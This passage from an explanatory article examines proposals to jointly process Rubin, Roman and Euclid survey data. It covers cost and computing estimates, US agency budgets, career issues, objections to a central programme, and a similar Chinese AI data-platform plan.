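Neither document gives a total in dollars. Chary estimated that the labour would cost a third as much as the smallest mission in Explorer, NASA's line of relatively cheap spacecraft. At an assumed $250,000 per work-year, including overheads, the 204 work-years of labour would cost about $51 million. The three telescopes cost more than $6 billion, so the labour would add less than 1%. Hardware, travel and computing would be extra.

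Rau and colleagues give no budget, saying only that the work can "likely" be done for a small fraction of the cost of the observatories. The older estimate supports this claim, though it covers a different set of tasks. It included a lot of software for data access, some of which now exists in the Rubin Science Platform and in HATS and LSDB, but it did not include building a training set for AI.

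#### What became of it

Chary and colleagues wanted to start building in October 2019 and have a working system by September 2022, but the agencies never funded the programme. Some of the people involved continued parts of the work. Peter Melchior developed scarlet and scarlet2, and Shoubaneh Hemmati and George Helou went on to build JAISP. Chary, Melchior, Jason Rhodes and Michael Wood-Vasey, who all supported the 2019 request, also co-wrote the call to action, which has 27 authors.

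The older plan was just as urgent. A section of the 2020 report is headed "The Time is Now!", and the reason was the same, that data would soon arrive and the projects would be too busy to combine them. That deadline passed without a system, and astronomers can still build one mainly because the telescopes were late. This is a reason to be a little sceptical of the warning that the present window "will not return". But waiting can also waste time, since the delay gave the surveys several more years to agree on common formats and they largely did not.

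### Is computing still a barrier?

Rau and colleagues write that computing "is no longer the barrier it was a decade ago", but they also ask universities and computing centres for much more computing power, including graphics processors, than any one survey's existing system provides. They don't estimate the amount.

The older plan does. A CPU hour is one hour of work by one processor core. The last column shows how long each job would take on a machine with 100,000 cores.

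| Task | CPU hours | Time on 100,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness records for microlensing in the crowded bulge | 10 million | 4 days |
| Basic joint catalogue from coadds in ten bands | 30 million | 12 days |
| Simulations to measure the catalogue's errors | 300 million | 4 months |
| Everything, including work by individual astronomers | About 1 billion | 14 months |

At the time, the largest allocation that Chary and colleagues knew of at the national supercomputing centres was 10 million hours, for the Planck space telescope. The basic catalogue needed three times as much, and the simulations needed thirty times as much.

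Astronomers have since run a computation roughly as large as the catalogue would need. The OpenUniverse2024 simulation took the equivalent of more than 6,000 years on an ordinary computer, or about 53 million hours. This shows that a basic joint catalogue is now feasible, even though an hour on an ordinary computer is not quite the same as a CPU hour.

The whole programme would need far more computing. Roman's main imaging survey has grown from 2,200 square degrees in the 2019 plan to about 5,000, and fitting every exposure separately would raise the total from 30 million CPU hours to between 300 million and 3 billion. At an assumed four cents per CPU hour, the catalogue and its simulations would cost about $13 million, and a billion hours would cost $40 million, not far below the cost of staff. Graphics processors, which scarlet2 can use, may reduce this a great deal, but nobody seems to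 have published an estimate for fitting all three surveys. The computing can be done, but it is much less certain that anyone can afford to do it repeatedly.

### What each group should do

Rau and colleagues address the research community first, but their longest list is for government.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Agencies | Joint grants with one agency in charge of selection; protected money for software and simulations; leaders whose main job is cross-survey work; template agreements between projects |
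| Observatories | A few small fields with fully public data from all the surveys; exchange of methods that work; coordinated observations |
| Universities and computing centres | Computers that are replaced regularly; copies of the images in the cloud; joint appointments between departments |
| Researchers | Use of existing platforms; open software; workshops and competitions; training that includes AI and several surveys |
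| Philanthropies and community organisations | Support for research groups and careers; help with shared standards; publicity for cross-survey science |

A researcher who needs Rubin and Roman equally may have to apply to NSF and NASA separately, and each panel can reasonably see half the project as the other agency's responsibility. If only one agency agrees to pay, half the project goes unfunded. Joint grants, awarded through a single competition with one agency in charge, would let one panel judge the whole proposal.

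The list doesn't name an institution to run the work. Rau and colleagues want the agencies' existing coordination to have the authority and money to commission joint products, but they don't say who would hire the staff, choose the priorities or decide when a catalogue was good enough to release. The 2020 design is still the most complete answer to those questions, but it relies on funding from US agencies, which have no authority over ESA or the Euclid Consortium. The core team could use Euclid's public data without permission but would need the consortium's help to understand faults in the images.

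#### Jobs for people who build software

Observatories employ permanent software staff, and some projects offer posts lasting several years, but each of these jobs is tied to one facility or project. Someone who specialises in combining Rubin's and Roman's images usually moves from one fixed-term contract to the next, and spends time on software that could have gone into papers. Rau and colleagues write that building shared tools is "currently not a wise career choice".

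They want posts for building shared tools, and they want institutions to maintain these posts after a grant ends. They also want researchers to cite software the way they cite papers. They point to research software engineers, whom some universities already employ to write and maintain scientific programs, and to the Catalyst fellowships of the LSST Discovery Alliance, a nonprofit that supports research with Rubin.

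The core team would need only about 16 or 17 people in its busiest years, according to the 2020 estimate. But losing even two of them would matter, especially if only they understood how one camera's faults affected another's measurements. This risk is a stronger argument for stable jobs than a general complaint about academic careers.

#### The role of philanthropy

The paper's requests to philanthropies are its vaguest. Rau and colleagues say donors could play "a catalytic role" in research groups, careers and the wider community. Rau works for a philanthropic organisation, which could take part in any programme that followed. Most of the other authors work at universities, observatories and research centres, and their scientific case doesn't depend on who pays.

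Private money could suit the trial in Euclid Deep Field South, which needs a small team for a few years and could begin without a joint decision by several agencies. It is less suited to a catalogue that has to be remade repeatedly until the 2030s. Rau and colleagues warn that short-term efforts dissolve when the funding ends.

### A precedent, and the present budgets

NSF and NASA have jointly funded collaborations before. The 2010 decadal survey found that no programme supported long collaborations between theorists at several institutions. In response, the two agencies set up Theoretical and Computational Astrophysics Networks (TCAN). The joint competition later lapsed, and NASA continued the programme alone. Rau and colleagues conclude that such programmes work but depend on the attention of individual officials unless they are made permanent.

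TCAN shows that two agencies can run one competition, but theory grants are easier to share than a processing system. When NSF left TCAN, NASA could keep funding theorists. If NSF left a joint processing programme, the remaining partners would still need Rubin's images, detailed knowledge of its camera, and new catalogues every year. An agreement for such a programme would have to specify what happens if a partner withdraws.

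The agencies' own budgets are also uncertain. For the 2027 financial year, the White House asked for $3.9 billion for NASA's science programmes (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The House committee approved $6 billion, $1.3 billion less than in 2026, and a Senate draft in November proposed $7.43 billion. For NSF, the House committee backed a 20% cut, while the Senate draft included a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Temporary funding runs to 11 December, and temporary funding laws normally stop agencies from starting new programmes.

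Joint processing would be a tiny part of any of these budgets. Twenty-four people at $250,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 0.1% of even the House figure for NASA science. But an agency that has to find $1.3 billion in savings will probably protect telescopes that are already working before it starts new work shared with other agencies.

Asking Congress to protect the money may not be enough either. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a newsletter on science policy, compared NSF's spending in 2024 and 2026. Total research spending was the same in both years, but the combined spending of the six traditional research directorates, one of which funds astronomy, fell by 16%. Congress had said that none should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell further. Much of the money went to a newer directorate for technology and partnerships, whose budget rose by 46%.

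AI programmes may therefore be a more promising source of money than astronomy budgets. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is already paying for the data service at Carnegie Mellon. These programmes might, however, fund the training set and the models but not the calibration that both depend on.

### The case against a central programme

The agencies say that each project should deliver what it promised before it takes on anything else. Chary and colleagues agreed that the projects would be "overwhelmed" by the errors in their own data before each release, and so argued for a separate team. Rau and colleagues add that the policy is circular, because agencies want evidence that joint processing is worth paying for, but astronomers need funding to produce that evidence.

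A separate team would still need the projects' help. The 2020 plan allowed for at most about four people a year to provide it, across all three projects. That is a small number, but the people who know a camera's faults best are also the ones a project can least spare just before a release. A trial in one small field would need less of their time than a full programme and would supply some of the missing evidence.

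Another objection is that astronomers can combine the data themselves when they need to. Many do, and this is probably the cheapest approach for a few hundred unusual galaxies. Rau and colleagues reply that each team then repeats the same expensive work and chooses its galaxies differently. If one team finds twice as many dwarf galaxies as another, nobody can easily tell whether the difference is real or comes from the software. A common catalogue would have one selection function, a measurement of how likely the survey was to detect each kind of object.

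Earlier combinations of Hubble and ground-based images support that reply. Chary reported that their positions disagreed by 0.1 to 0.2 arcseconds, and that astronomers discovered this only after Gaia gave them a better reference. Teams had also adjusted the brightness scales of single filters by nearly arbitrary amounts to make photometric redshifts agree better with known ones. Those fields covered two square degrees or less, and expert teams worked on them for years. The adjustments may have been acceptable for studying how galaxies grow, but they would not be acceptable for weak lensing.

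The strongest objection to a new body is that it might duplicate existing work. The Rubin and Euclid teams have spent years planning shared data products, a Roman science team is preparing joint catalogues with Rubin, and Euclid's pipeline already uses images from several other surveys. Rau and colleagues' statement that no funded programme exists to do this on real data therefore seems too broad, at least for pairs of telescopes.

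The call to action asks researchers to avoid duplication by using existing platforms instead of building new ones. Chary likewise said that the 2019 plan would not repeat the projects' own calibration. Current efforts leave out less than the call to action suggests. They lack a fit that uses all three telescopes, simulations to test it, and someone responsible for finding out why two joint catalogues disagree. A programme limited to those tasks would be cheaper and easier to defend than one that also built its own archive and platform.

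### A Chinese plan with a leader and a date

Astronomers in China made a similar proposal a month after the call to action. The National Astronomical Observatories and more than ten universities and institutes want to build a shared AI platform for processing astronomical data, according to Gan (2026), *我国天文学界倡议建设“新型智能社区”* ("Chinese astronomers propose a new kind of intelligent community"). The platform would serve the planned Chinese Space Station Telescope, the Einstein Probe X-ray satellite, the ground-based Wide Field Survey Telescope and others.

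The Chinese group sees much the same problems. Data from different telescopes sit in separate systems, and scientists spend too much time processing them. The group also wants to turn proven processing methods into reusable products that carry their makers' names, which would give software builders some of the credit that Rau and colleagues want them to get.

The Chinese plan differs mainly in that it specifies who is in charge. The National Astronomical Observatories would set the technical standards and supply the core developers. The largest surveys would connect first. Most of the telescopes are national projects, so the organisers don't have to reconcile three US agencies with a European one. The organisers plan to start a trial in early 2027 and hope to have an open platform in about two years.

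Gan mentions no budget and gives few technical details. The plan is to combine information from different instruments and wavelengths, but Gan doesn't specify joint pixel processing. A platform that only offered finished catalogues through one interface could meet the 2027 date without separating blended objects.
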